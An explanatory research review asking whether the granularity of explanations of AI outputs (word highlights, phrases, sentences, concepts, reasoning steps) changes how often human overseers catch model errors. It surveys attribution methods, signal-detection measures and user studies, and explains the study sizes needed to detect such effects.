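# Does explanation granularity change whether human overseers catch model errors?

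## What is explanation granularity, and how is catching an error measured?

Explanation granularity is the size of the unit that each piece of information in an explanation of an AI system's output applies to. For a program that sorts email into genuine and fraudulent messages, an explanation may mark single words, mark whole sentences, or name a general property such as time pressure. A chatbot may give a confidence figure for every word of its answer or a single figure for the whole answer. Overseers are the people who must decide whether to accept, reject or correct a model's output. If the size of the unit affects how many errors they notice, designers can improve oversight by changing it. If it affects only how much overseers trust the model, changing it may do nothing for safety, or may do harm.

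Human oversight has a wider meaning in law and engineering than in experiments on explanations. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task by monitoring the system and intervening where necessary. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Some oversight is slow and applies to a whole system, e.g. retraining a model whose performance has drifted. Experiments on explanations deal almost entirely with real-time oversight, where someone corrects or overrides a single output before it does damage. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, success at detecting errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. An explanation can make an error easier to see, but it can't give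 an overseer the authority to correct it. Detecting errors is also central to scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people supervise models on work they can't fully check unaided.

### One sentence at seven levels

Suppose a university's IT department emails its staff: "This is not urgent, but please confirm your password by Friday." The email also contains a greeting and a telephone number. A model labels the email fraudulent and gives that label a probability of 0.70. The label is wrong, and an overseer has to decide whether to accept it.

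A common way to explain such a label is feature attribution, a score for each part of the input saying how much it contributed to the model's prediction. The simplest method removes or masks one part and observes how the output changes. In the notation of Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, the score of a part s is

score(s) = S(original input) − S(input without s)

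where S is any number that summarises the output, here the probability of "fraudulent". If the probability falls to 0.45 when "password" disappears, the word scores +0.25. The table applies the same idea to larger units and adds the levels at which deletion no longer makes sense. All the figures are invented.

| Level | What the overseer might see |
|---|---|
| Word | "password" +0.25; "urgent" +0.10; "not" −0.15 |
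| Phrase | "confirm your password" +0.40; "not urgent" −0.08 |
| Sentence | the whole sentence +0.50; the greeting 0.00 |
| Tree | all these scores together, each word nested under its phrase and each phrase under the sentence |
| Concept | asks for credentials: yes; time pressure: yes |
| Reasoning step | The sender wants a password. Genuine departments never ask for one. So the email is fraudulent. |
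| Whole answer | fraudulent, 70% confident |

Each display gives the overseer a different way to catch an error. At word level, "urgent" counts as evidence of fraud, although the writer has denied any urgency. At phrase level, "not urgent" counts slightly against fraud. The phrase's score (−0.08) differs from the sum of its words' scores (−0.05) because the model reads the words together. A hierarchical explanation, the tree in the table, is designed to show such interactions. The sentence score shows the overseer little more than where to look. A concept-level explanation, which uses human-readable properties, makes it very easy to see that the model has wrongly marked "time pressure" as present in an email that disclaims it. The weak point in the reasoning steps is a false generalisation about IT departments, which helps only an overseer who knows it is false.

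These levels do not lie on a single scale. Words, phrases and sentences have a length in the text, but a concept does not, and a reasoning step is part of the output. "Word-level" also has two meanings. Monteiro Paes and colleagues score the words of the input, whereas Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, colour the words of the model's answer and compare that display with one score per reasoning step and one score for the entire response. Monteiro Paes and colleagues score sentences first and then break a chosen few into phrases or words, partly to save computation, and they say it is unclear which level users would find most useful.

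The displays also differ in faithfulness, which is how accurately they reflect what the model computed. A deletion score at least records how the model behaves when the text changes, whereas a written rationale is more text from the same model. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that it is still unclear whether a language model's output is faithful to the reasoning it displays.

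### The unit, the information and the judgement

Experiments that change the unit often change something else too, and the most troublesome such change is in the kind of information shown. An explanation in the strict sense gives the reason why a model produced an output. An error flag marks a part of the output that is probably wrong. An uncertainty cue estimates how likely a word, a step or an answer is to be wrong. All three can appear as the same red highlight. Red on a word may mean that the word influenced the model (an attribution), that the model was uncertain about it, or that someone should check it. An overseer who mistakes an attribution for an error flag will look for the error in the wrong place.

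Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, kept the unit of explanation fixed and changed the information. Thirty programmers completed coding tasks with suggestions from Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, under three conditions. The first had no highlights. The second highlighted tokens (words or fragments of words) to which the model had given a low probability while writing, as uncertainty cues. The third highlighted the tokens that a programmer would most probably have to change, which the researchers identified by asking nine other programmers to repair the same suggestions and counting how many changed each token.

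One code suggestion contained "1" where the program needed "−1". The edit-based highlight marked the faulty expression, while the probability-based highlight marked a function name that had low probability only because many names would have worked. People finished faster and made more targeted changes with the edit-based highlights, but the probability-based highlights gave no benefit over code without highlights. The edit-based highlights came from people who had already fixed the same programs, so the experiment shows what nearly ideal highlights can do and probably overstates what a product could achieve. It still shows that highlights of the same size can have quite different effects.

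The reverse design holds the information constant and changes the unit. In *More Than Words* (2021), human judges labelled texts with no highlights, highlighted tokens or highlighted sentences. The researchers highlighted 10% of the text in both highlighted arms, so only the distribution of the highlighting differed. Few experiments isolate the effect of the unit this well. Villavicencio and colleagues gave every participant the same answers to medical questions, but the scores differed in source and format as well as unit. Word-level scores came from the model's token probabilities and appeared as a heat map, the whole-answer score was the model's own estimate and appeared as a bar, and step-level scores appeared in an interactive diagram of arguments for and against the answer. The researchers argue that each level has its own estimation methods, and that a uniform method would force some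 levels into an unnatural form. That is a fair justification for someone choosing between existing products, but the effect of unit size still can't be separated from the effect of the diagram.

The unit that the overseer judges can also differ from the unit of the explanation. In *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (2023), bilingual speakers saw highlighted phrases in a Portuguese text and its English translation, but had to decide whether the translation as a whole contained an accuracy error. In *QED* (2020), raters saw highlighted sentences or finer explanations, but had to mark an entire answer correct or incorrect. A person in such a study can reject a bad output because of a highlight on a harmless phrase, and the researchers will count this as a success. Vasconcelos and her co-authors could observe which tokens people changed, which is a stricter test because people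 have to find an error to fix it. This mismatch is greater with language models. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025), Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues point out that someone may accept the general direction of an answer while doubting one of its factual claims, so a single accept-or-reject decision no longer captures what the person relied on.

### What researchers count

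When an overseer can only accept or reject an output, two proportions describe their performance. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the person rejects or corrects, and the false alarm rate is the share of right outputs they reject. Overreliance means accepting a wrong output, so its rate is one minus the catch rate. Ibrahim and her co-authors stress that overreliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is a state of mind; people who are short of time may rely on a system they distrust. Either rate is hard to interpret without a label-only condition for comparison, in which people see the model's answer without any explanation.

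Many papers instead report measures that mix the two rates. Team accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct after the person has accepted or overruled the model. On a two-way choice, rejecting a wrong output leaves the right one, but with four options a person can reject one wrong answer and choose another, so a rise in the catch rate need not raise team accuracy by the same amount. Agreement is the share of final decisions that match the model's, so it counts good and bad acceptances alike. It also can't distinguish a person who deferred to the model from one who would have reached the same answer alone, as Ibrahim and colleagues describe. To separate these cases, some researchers ask for an answer before showing the advice, then record how often people switch (the "switch fraction") or, for numerical estimates, how far they move ("weight of advice"). The translation study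 uses recall, which is the same as the catch rate, and precision, which is the share of rejected outputs that were wrong.

Other measures rely on what people tell the researcher. Atakishiyev and his co-authors define trust as the willingness to adopt a system and believe its conclusions, and experimenters usually measure it with a rating scale. Ease ratings cover usability and mental effort. In the crowd study of 75 people in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022), participants also rated the statement "The explanation helps me to decide if the answer is correct." This rating measures an opinion about error detection, so an explanation that leads people to accept mistakes could still score well. Preference studies, which are still in use, have the same limit. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), twelve people ranked explanations of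 fact-checks for helpfulness, coverage, consistency and other qualities. Their rankings help a designer who wants readable explanations, but they don't measure how often people catch errors.

Simulatability is harder to classify. It measures how well a person can predict the model's output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) separates forward simulation, where the person predicts the output from an input and an explanation, from counterfactual simulation, where the person sees one input with its output and explanation and then predicts the output for an altered input. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) withheld the model's classification during all 20 test trials because participants could otherwise have read off the answer. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) balances the model's right and wrong outputs across the test items so that participants can't succeed by working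 out the true label and assuming the model got it right.

Predicting a model's output and catching its errors are separate skills. Someone who has learned that the email filter labels any message mentioning a password as fraudulent will confidently predict "fraudulent" for the IT department's message, but may not know whether the department sent it. Knowing how a model behaves could well help an overseer who also knows the subject, but a simulation score doesn't measure subject knowledge.

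### Discernment and willingness to accept

Overseers can raise their catch rate just by rejecting more outputs, and someone who rejects everything catches every error. Psychologists developed signal detection theory to handle the same problem in studies of people listening for faint tones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to overseers who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. In this theory, each output makes the overseer suspicious to some degree, and the overseer rejects it if that suspicion exceeds a personal threshold. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but the distributions for correct and wrong outputs overlap.

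An explanation can therefore act in two ways. It can pull the distributions apart, which makes wrong outputs look more different from right ones, or it can move the threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas for telling these apart. If a hit is the rejection of a wrong output, they read

d′ = z(hit) − z(false alarm)

c = −(z(hit) + z(false alarm)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Discernment, d′, is the distance between the two distributions. The criterion, c, is the location of the threshold. A positive c means that someone is inclined to accept and rejects only when quite suspicious.

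Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on a two-way choice, and two groups of overseers see different explanations. Group A rejects 55% of the wrong outputs and 15% of the right ones, while group B rejects 40% and 8%. Team accuracy is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.55 = 79.0% for group A and 0.80 × 0.92 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 81.6% for group B.

| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 55% | 40% |
| False alarm rate | 15% | 8% |
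| Team accuracy | 79.0% | 81.6% |
| Agreement with the model | 77.0% | 85.6% |
| d′ | 1.16 | 1.15 |
| c | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Errors accepted per 1,000 outputs | 90 | 120 |

Team accuracy is higher in arm B than in arm A, where it is even lower than the model's accuracy alone. Precision is also higher in arm B, at 56% compared with 48%. But people in arm B let through a third more errors. Their discernment is practically the same as in arm A, so the explanation in arm B has changed only their willingness to accept the model's answers.

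Whether a hospital or a bank should prefer arm A or arm B depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how often the model is right. Arm A is the better choice once an accepted error does about 1.9 times the damage of a false alarm. With these rates, arm B has the higher team accuracy only when the model is right more than about 68% of the time. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, arm A would lead by 70% to 66%. Two laboratories could therefore run the same comparison and reach opposite conclusions if their test sets had different proportions of wrong outputs.

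This pattern occurs in real data. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. It compared the usual workflow, where a person receives the AI's advice and then decides, with one where a person and the AI judge independently and a second person settles any disagreement. The independent workflow was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall. It was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy still rose because the AI was right 77% of the time. The study compared workflows rather than explanations, but it shows that a better average can hide worse performance on the AI's errors.

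Berger and his co-authors also estimated d′ and c for the people who received advice. They count accepting correct advice as the hit, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, and this can mislead anyone comparing papers. Discernment was poor: when the AI contradicted a person's first judgement, people adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong, which corresponds to a d′ of roughly 0.43. In four of the datasets, some people also saw explanations, in 16 conditions, and Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern in discernment or bias.

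These formulas assume that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong outputs, which one pair of rates per arm cannot test. Subtracting the false alarm rate from the catch rate instead gives 40 points for arm A and 32 for arm B, which would lead a researcher to conclude that discernment had fallen. If overseers rate how sure they are on a graded scale, the researcher gets several pairs of rates per arm and can check the assumption. When a study offers only accept-or-reject decisions, it is safest to rely on the two raw rates and use d′ to help interpret them.

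### How many wrong outputs a study needs

Only wrong outputs carry information about the catch rate, and most experiments contain few of them. Suppose that researchers want to tell a catch rate of 50% from one of 60%, with the customary 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The number of judgements of wrong outputs required in each arm is approximately

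n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

and a slightly fuller version of the formula gives 388, so about 390. If the test items mirror a model that is right 80% of the time, each arm needs some 1,950 judgements in total. For a model that is right 98% of the time the figure is 19,500.

That calculation treats every judgement as independent, but judgements from one person are correlated because a trusting person tends to be trusting throughout. The usual correction multiplies the required number of judgements by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wrong outputs each person judges and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same person. In the medical study by Villavicencio and his co-authors, each of the four arms had 48 people, and each person judged four wrong answers and four right ones, which makes 192 judgements of wrong answers per arm. They planned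 the study assuming a correlation of 0.20, which gives a multiplier of 1.6. The 192 judgements are then equivalent to about 120 independent ones, and the smallest change from a 50% catch rate that the study could reliably detect is around 18 points. To detect a 10-point change, it would have needed about 155 people per arm. Everyone also judged the same four wrong answers, so adding participants would not show whether the result holds for other mistakes.

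*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) tests concept-level explanations. In its email experiment, each participant saw ten emails drawn at random from a pool with 24 correct predictions and six wrong ones, so participants saw two wrong predictions on average. Such small numbers also cause problems for d′, because z has no finite value at 0% or 100%. Someone with a true catch rate of 50% who judges two wrong outputs will score 0% or 100% half the time. Researchers then have to pool participants or adjust the extreme scores.

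A balanced test set gives raters more errors to catch. *QED* used 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, and the raters knew that the system was wrong about half the time. People who expect that many errors will probably reject answers more readily than an overseer who sees one error in fifty answers, so a balanced study is likely to overstate the catch rate in everyday oversight. A comparison between two arms of a study is less affected because both groups expect the same error rate.

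Small samples also distort which results reach the abstract. In the two-arm example, detecting the fall in the catch rate from 55% to 40% would take about 175 judgements of wrong outputs per arm, or around 870 judgements of all outputs per arm at the model's natural error rate. Detecting the accompanying rise in team accuracy, from 79.0% to 81.6%, would take roughly 3,700 per arm. A study of ordinary size that reports only accuracy would most likely find no difference between the explanations, even though people in one arm accepted a third more of the model's mistakes.

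## Do word-level highlights help people catch errors?

Feature attributions for text usually appear as a heatmap, or saliency map, in which each word's background colour shows its score. To catch errors this way, an overseer has to know what the scores mean, read them accurately from the colours, and notice when they point to a mistake. Most of the experiments test only one of these steps.

### How a word gets its score

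Deletion scores, which test one word at a time, work poorly when words affect each other's meaning, because the scores then don't add up to the output. Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players, solve that problem. They require the model's prediction with only the words in S present, for every possible set S of the words. *Explainability-Based Token Replacement on LLM-Generated Text* (2025) writes this prediction as f(S).

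A model that scores reviews from negative to positive might give 0 to an empty text, −0.2 to "not", +0.8 to "good" and −0.7 to "not good". A word's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words one at a time to the empty text.

| Order of arrival | Change when "not" arrives | Change when "good" arrives |
|---|---|---|
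| "not", then "good" | −0.2 − 0 = −0.2 | −0.7 − (−0.2) = −0.5 |
| "good", then "not" | −0.7 − 0.8 = −1.5 | 0.8 − 0 = +0.8 |
| Average | −0.85 | +0.15 |

The two values sum to −0.7, the model's score for the phrase. But the display shows "good" in the colour for positive words, even though the model correctly treated the phrase as negative. Taken separately, the words would score −0.2 and +0.8, or +0.6 together, so −1.3 of the final score comes from their combination. The Shapley rule splits that amount equally, adding −0.65 to each word's score, which leaves "good" at +0.15. A word-level display can't show the −1.3 separately, so an overseer could easily conclude that the model had overlooked the negation and reject a correct output.

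For a text of n words, the Shapley value of word i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out word i, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in S arrive before it. A fifty-word text has about 10¹⁵ such selections, so SHAP, the usual method for computing these scores, estimates them from far fewer.

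LIME, another common method, also deletes words. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes how LIME generates many altered copies of a text, gives more weight to those closest to the original, and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses. Its coefficients become the word scores. In the two-word example, if each deleted word halves a copy's weight, a plain weighted fit gives −1.07 to "not" and −0.07 to "good", compared with −1.5 and −0.5 from simple deletion. So the score for "good" is slightly positive, slightly negative or clearly negative depending on the method, even though the model and the phrase are the same. Running LIME twice on the same text can also give different scores.

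Integrated gradients scores words using the network's gradients instead of deleting words. It starts from a blank input, moves towards the real text in small steps, and adds up how sensitive the output is to each word along the way. The scores sum to the difference between the output for the real text and the output for the blank one. As with Shapley values, this means that even an effect that comes from a whole phrase has to be assigned to its individual words.

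### How people misread the colours

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people can read word-level highlights correctly. Fifty crowdworkers saw 150 sentences from online reviews, coloured in randomly assigned shades of red, and rated how important one word in each was to the model on a scale from 1 to 7. Only the colour carried information about importance, so anything else that systematically affected the ratings distorted them.

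Colour had by far the largest influence on ratings, which means that people broadly understood the display. In the researchers' statistical model of some 7,400 ratings, colour had an F statistic of 729. F measures how clearly an influence stands out from noise, and doesn't translate directly into rating points. Word length had an F of only 4.2, but its effect was still highly significant. Ratings rose with length up to about eight characters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that a longer word looks more important because it fills a larger coloured box. People also gave lower ratings to words in longer sentences, and their ratings rose gradually over the session.

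For error detection, the more worrying distortion came from people's own opinions. Participants gave strongly positive or negative words higher ratings than the colours justified, apparently because they answered the easier question of what mattered to them. One participant gave a full stop marked in red a 3, unsure why punctuation would matter. A review classifier that relies on a full stop is probably faulty, so an overseer should take that red mark very seriously rather than discount it for looking odd, as this participant did.

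The same team ran two further studies to check how far the results generalise. In one, 25 German speakers rated words in a fact-checking task. In the other, 60 people rated English reviews with real integrated-gradients scores. Word length distorted the ratings in both. In the German study, a word entirely in capitals also gained 1.91 on the model's underlying rating scale, although the standard error was 0.96. The English study also tried replacing colours with bars, which gave every word the same drawing area. This removed the effect of word length, but people still judged each word relative to the others in its sentence.

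The colour of neighbouring words can also distort how people read a highlight. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate the importance of single words in 150 Wikipedia sentences, such as "York" in a sentence about a company in New York. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP scores. With random scores, a word seemed more important when the word to its left was strongly coloured and the two formed a common phrase, as "New" and "York" do. If the two words were unrelated, a strongly coloured neighbour made the word seem less important by contrast.

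These effects were small. With random scores, the difference between a phrase partner and an unrelated word on the left ranged from roughly −0.3 to +0.6 on the underlying scale, and the spillover within phrases was only just significant (p = 0.038). With SHAP scores, the spillover came from the right-hand neighbour instead. The researchers suspect this is because SHAP scores within a sentence depend on each other. The reversal makes it hard to predict how any particular heatmap will mislead readers. In both experiments, people read a phrase as a unit even when the display scored its words separately. Larger units may therefore be worth trying, but only a direct comparison can show whether they help people catch more errors. Neither team asked participants to accept or reject anything, so separate experiments are needed to show whether such misreadings affect decisions.

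### Decisions when the model is right and when it is wrong

The largest of these experiments, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), recruited 1,626 people for three tasks. In the two tasks that used word highlights, crowdworkers decided whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, with about 100 people in each arm. They had help from RoBERTa, a small language model by current standards, trained here as a classifier. Earlier studies had mostly used models far more accurate than the participants, so people could do well by following the model's answers. Bansal and colleagues chose reviews on which the model was right 84% of the time, close to the accuracy of people working alone, and paid a bonus that nobody could earn by copying the model.

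Participants in the comparison arm saw the model's label and its confidence, which is slightly more than a label-only condition would show. A second arm added LIME highlights for the predicted label. On beer reviews, final accuracy was 89% without highlights and 88% with them (p = 0.24). The difference on book reviews was also not statistically significant (p = 0.22).

Those averages combine opposite effects. On beer reviews, people with highlights did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong, as one would expect if highlights simply made them more likely to agree with the model. On book reviews, however, highlights raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Most of the book reviews the model got wrong were easy for people working alone, and participants learned the correct answer after every review, so they may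 have noticed the model's obvious mistakes and stopped trusting it.

The model mislabelled only eight of the 50 reviews in each set. With about 100 participants in each arm, that gave some 800 judgements of wrong labels per arm, but they all concerned the same eight reviews. The opposite results for beer and books could therefore reflect which errors happened to be in each set. They don't show that word highlights make people catch fewer errors in general, although researchers often cite the study for a similar claim about explanations as a whole.

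Bansal and colleagues also tested displays that included evidence against the model's prediction. One version highlighted words for both labels in different colours, and another did so only when the model's confidence was low. The second version made people agree less often with uncertain predictions, as intended. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly, because people who doubted a label still had to work out the right one.

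A more recent experiment includes a genuine label-only condition and uses a far larger language model, OpenAI's GPT-4. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 supplied the labels and marked the parts of the text it considered good praise. These marks can be longer than a word, and they come from the model's own account instead of a calculation like SHAP. Each participant made 20 judgements in each of five interfaces. In every interface with AI labels, four of the 20 labels were wrong.

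Averaged over both groups, people caught 29% of the wrong labels in the label-only condition and 28% with highlights. Highlighting had no significant effect on overreliance (p = 0.48). Each condition had 380 judgements of wrong labels, about enough to detect a ten-point change, so a large benefit is unlikely. Highlights nearly doubled the time per judgement, from 5.9 to 11.1 seconds for tutors and from 6.9 to 12.6 seconds for the others. The choice of errors may have limited how much the highlights could help, because in three of the four wrong labels good praise was labelled ineffective, and GPT-4 may have had little to highlight in those cases.

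The label itself reduced accuracy far more. Without an AI label, participants judged about 47% of the same kind of items correctly. Seeing a wrong label lowered that by about 18 percentage points, and highlights recovered none of the loss.

Yao's (2026) master's thesis at Leiden University, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, measured this loss more directly. Seventy people judged 25 short news items as true or fake, first alone and then again after seeing one of five interfaces. The first interface had no AI. The second showed a label with the model's score, and the third added all the SHAP word highlights at once. In the fourth, participants clicked to reveal the 24 strongest highlights three at a time. The fifth combined this with a warning that the model may fail on satire, ambiguous framing or unfamiliar events. Yao chose the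 items so that ten of the 25 labels were wrong. The labels came from a fake-news classifier built on RoBERTa, so even this recent study is weak evidence about people overseeing current language models.

The rates below come from the final judgements. Each row is based on 140 judgements of wrong labels and 210 of right ones. The confidence figures are average changes in confidence between the first and second judgement, on a scale from 0 to 100.

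| Display | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and score | 39.3% | 8.6% | +5.1 |
| All highlights at once | 38.6% | 9.0% | +8.1 |
| Highlights revealed in steps | 41.4% | 5.7% | +10.3 |
| Highlights in steps, with warning | 47.9% | 12.4% | +4.6 |

Adding all the highlights at once changed the outcome of one of the 140 judgements of wrong labels. The estimated odds ratio for accepting a wrong label was 1.04, with an interval from 0.72 to 1.50. That is compatible with anything from about eight fewer accepted errors per hundred to about nine more, so the thesis can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

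Participants missed some of these errors even though their first judgement was right. In the arm that showed all the highlights at once, they had the right answer for 100 of the 140 wrongly labelled items before they saw the label. They abandoned it in 46 of those cases once the label and highlights appeared, compared with 45 cases when they saw only the label.

People who saw the highlights revealed in steps switched to a wrong answer only 31 times, but this apparent improvement was not statistically significant in Yao's analysis. They had also agreed with the model more often before seeing its advice, which left fewer answers to switch. They spent a median of 7.8 seconds on the display, compared with 4.0 seconds for the static highlights, so any benefit could come from the extra time. The warning produced the highest catch rate and the highest false alarm rate. Discernment (d′) was about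 1.1, the same as for the bare label, so the warning seems only to have made people more willing to reject the model's advice.

### Highlights that people like

Highlights might make people feel better informed even if they barely change the catch rate. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) compared what people thought of highlights with how well they judged answers. The 136 participants read short passages, each with a question and an answer supposedly from an AI, and decided whether the answer was correct. Everyone saw four correct and four incorrect answers but didn't know the proportion. Most of the answers came from BERT, an early language model.

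Five of the nine arms concerned highlighting. Two highlighted the 15 words scored highest by integrated gradients or conservative LRP, which traces the output back through the network's layers. A third showed highlights that other people had made to justify the answer. The fourth highlighted only the answer in the passage, and the fifth had no highlights.

One question was which title Genghis Khan received after his death. The passage gives the title as Khagan, but the AI answered "founder of the Yuan dynasty". The LRP map highlighted words such as "posthumously declared", which appear next to the wrong answer and seem to fit the question. A faithful attribution shows what the model relied on, which here was misleading text, so it can make a wrong answer look supported.

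Participants rated the human highlights as much more helpful than the machine ones. The gap was 1.2 points on a five-point scale for integrated gradients, the display they found least helpful. Yet they judged 72% of the answers correctly with human highlights, 81% with integrated gradients and 79% without highlights. These differences were not significant (p = 0.28), and with 15 or 16 people per arm the experiment could only have detected very large ones. The wrong answers also differed between some arms, because the human highlights accompanied answers from humans.

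Across all nine arms, people caught 52% of the wrong answers and rejected 5% of the right ones, so they leaned strongly towards acceptance even though half of the answers were wrong. Participants who trusted the AI more made more mistakes (r = −0.38), as did those who found the explanations more helpful (r = −0.26). Pafla and colleagues see a dilemma, since a convincing explanation of a wrong answer makes the error harder to notice. The correlations fit that account, but they would also appear if careful readers spotted the errors and trusted the AI less as a result. Distrust would also help people avoid mistakes in a test where half the answers are wrong.

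Bansal and colleagues found a similar gap between opinion and performance. On beer reviews, 53% of participants found explanations useful when a researcher had picked the most convincing phrases by hand, compared with 38% for the LIME version, but the hand-picked phrases did not make people significantly more accurate.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect little from highlights on short texts. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction can't improve the decisions of an ideal reasoner who already has both, because it adds no information about whether the prediction is right. It can still help real people, who overlook things and run out of time, but only by drawing their attention to something they would have missed. There isn't much to miss in a beer review that takes 17 seconds to judge.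 Pafla and colleagues also suggest that their passages of up to 175 words may have been too short for highlights to be useful, and that results might differ for longer documents. None of the experiments above tested longer documents.

Broader comparisons also find little gain from adding explanations to a prediction. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), accuracy rose from 24.6% for people working alone to between 53.5% and 60.5% with AI support. Adding heatmaps, written explanations or probabilities to the AI's prediction did not significantly change accuracy. Neither result shows separately how often people caught the AI's errors.

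The most direct evidence on the catch rate is therefore the pair of near-zero differences that Chen and Yao found, which went in opposite directions for beer and book reviews. The evidence that word highlights increase trust is weaker than their reputation suggests. Pafla and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between the types of highlight. The clearest hint of an increase is in Yao's data, where people who saw all the highlights at once gained three more points of confidence in their own final answers than people who saw only the label and score, but caught no more of the model's errors.

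## Do phrases and sentences work better than single words?

People read "New York" as one unit even when a heatmap scores its two words separately, so phrases or sentences might suit readers better than single words. Two of the experiments below directly compare single words with larger units, and neither establishes that larger units help people catch errors. Catch rates rose in studies of translation and question answering, but the phrases and sentences in those studies also gave people information that word scores don't contain.

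### Two ways to score a larger unit

A program can score a phrase by adding up the scores of its words, or by removing the whole phrase and measuring how the output changes. The two methods can give very different results. In the earlier example, the review classifier gave "not good" −0.7 and an empty text 0. Deleting one word at a time scores "not" at −1.5 and "good" at −0.5, which add up to −2.0, but removing both words together scores the phrase at −0.7. The sum is too large because it counts twice the effect that the words have only in combination.

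Shapley values avoid this double counting, so here they also add up to −0.7. In longer texts, adding up word values can still give a different result from scoring the phrase as a unit. Suppose an effect of −0.6 appears only when "hardly", "ever" and "works" occur together. The Shapley rule gives each word −0.2, so the values for "hardly" and "ever" add up to −0.4. If the program treats "hardly ever" as a single unit, the rule splits the effect equally between that unit and "works", so "hardly ever" gets −0.3.

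Removing whole phrases or sentences takes far fewer model calls than removing single words. SHAP and LIME both rely on many altered copies of a text, and a text has far fewer sentences than words. Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, give figures for Wikipedia passages that average 137.7 words in 5.1 sentences. Such a passage has about 2.8 × 10⁴¹ possible copies with words missing, but only about 34 with sentences missing. Twenty model calls would cover 58% of the sentence combinations and practically none of the word combinations. Adding up word scores to score a phrase or sentence saves no model calls, because the program has to compute the word scores first.

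Text with a sentence missing also looks more like ordinary prose than text with random words missing, and a model may behave oddly on text unlike anything in its training data. Rychener and colleagues removed either a sentence or the same number of random words from 10,000 passages and measured how far BERT's internal representations moved from those of the original texts. The distance was 4.1 when they removed a sentence and 8.6 when they removed random words.

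They also tested explanations of a model that decided whether a passage answered a question. An accurate explanation should have picked out the sentence containing the answer. The method that removed whole sentences scored 89 out of 100 for overlap with that sentence, using ten altered copies of each passage. Adding up LIME's word scores gave an overlap of 38 with ten copies and 58 with a hundred. The sentence method also chose its copies differently from LIME, so unit size may not explain the whole gap.

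Sentence rankings are also steadier than word rankings, but only when the program removes whole sentences. In *More Than Words*, researchers ran SHAP ten times on each text and checked how far the top-scoring quarter of units overlapped between runs. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the overlap was 12 to 67 percentage points higher for sentences than for words when the program removed whole sentences. When it added up word scores to get sentence scores, the overlap for sentences ranged from 17 points lower to 13 points higher.

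This is probably because SHAP could often compute the sentence scores for film reviews exactly but always had to estimate the word scores. The researchers ran SHAP with up to 2,048 altered copies plus two for each unit, which is enough to try every combination of sentences in a text of up to 11 sentences, and the reviews averaged ten. Sentences lose some of this advantage in long texts. The Wikipedia articles averaged 117 sentences, and the important sentences differed more than the important words between two separately trained models with nearly identical predictions.

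### Faithfulness and choice of unit

A steady score can still be a poor guide to what the model used. In another test, *More Than Words* removed the highest-scoring units from a text one after another until the model changed its prediction. For a BERT model on film reviews, this meant removing 15% of the text when going by word scores and 61% when going by sentence scores. For Wikipedia articles, the figures were 38% and 57%. The important words were scattered across many sentences, so removing whole sentences also removed a lot of irrelevant text. A highlight on one sentence can therefore leave out much of what the model relied on.

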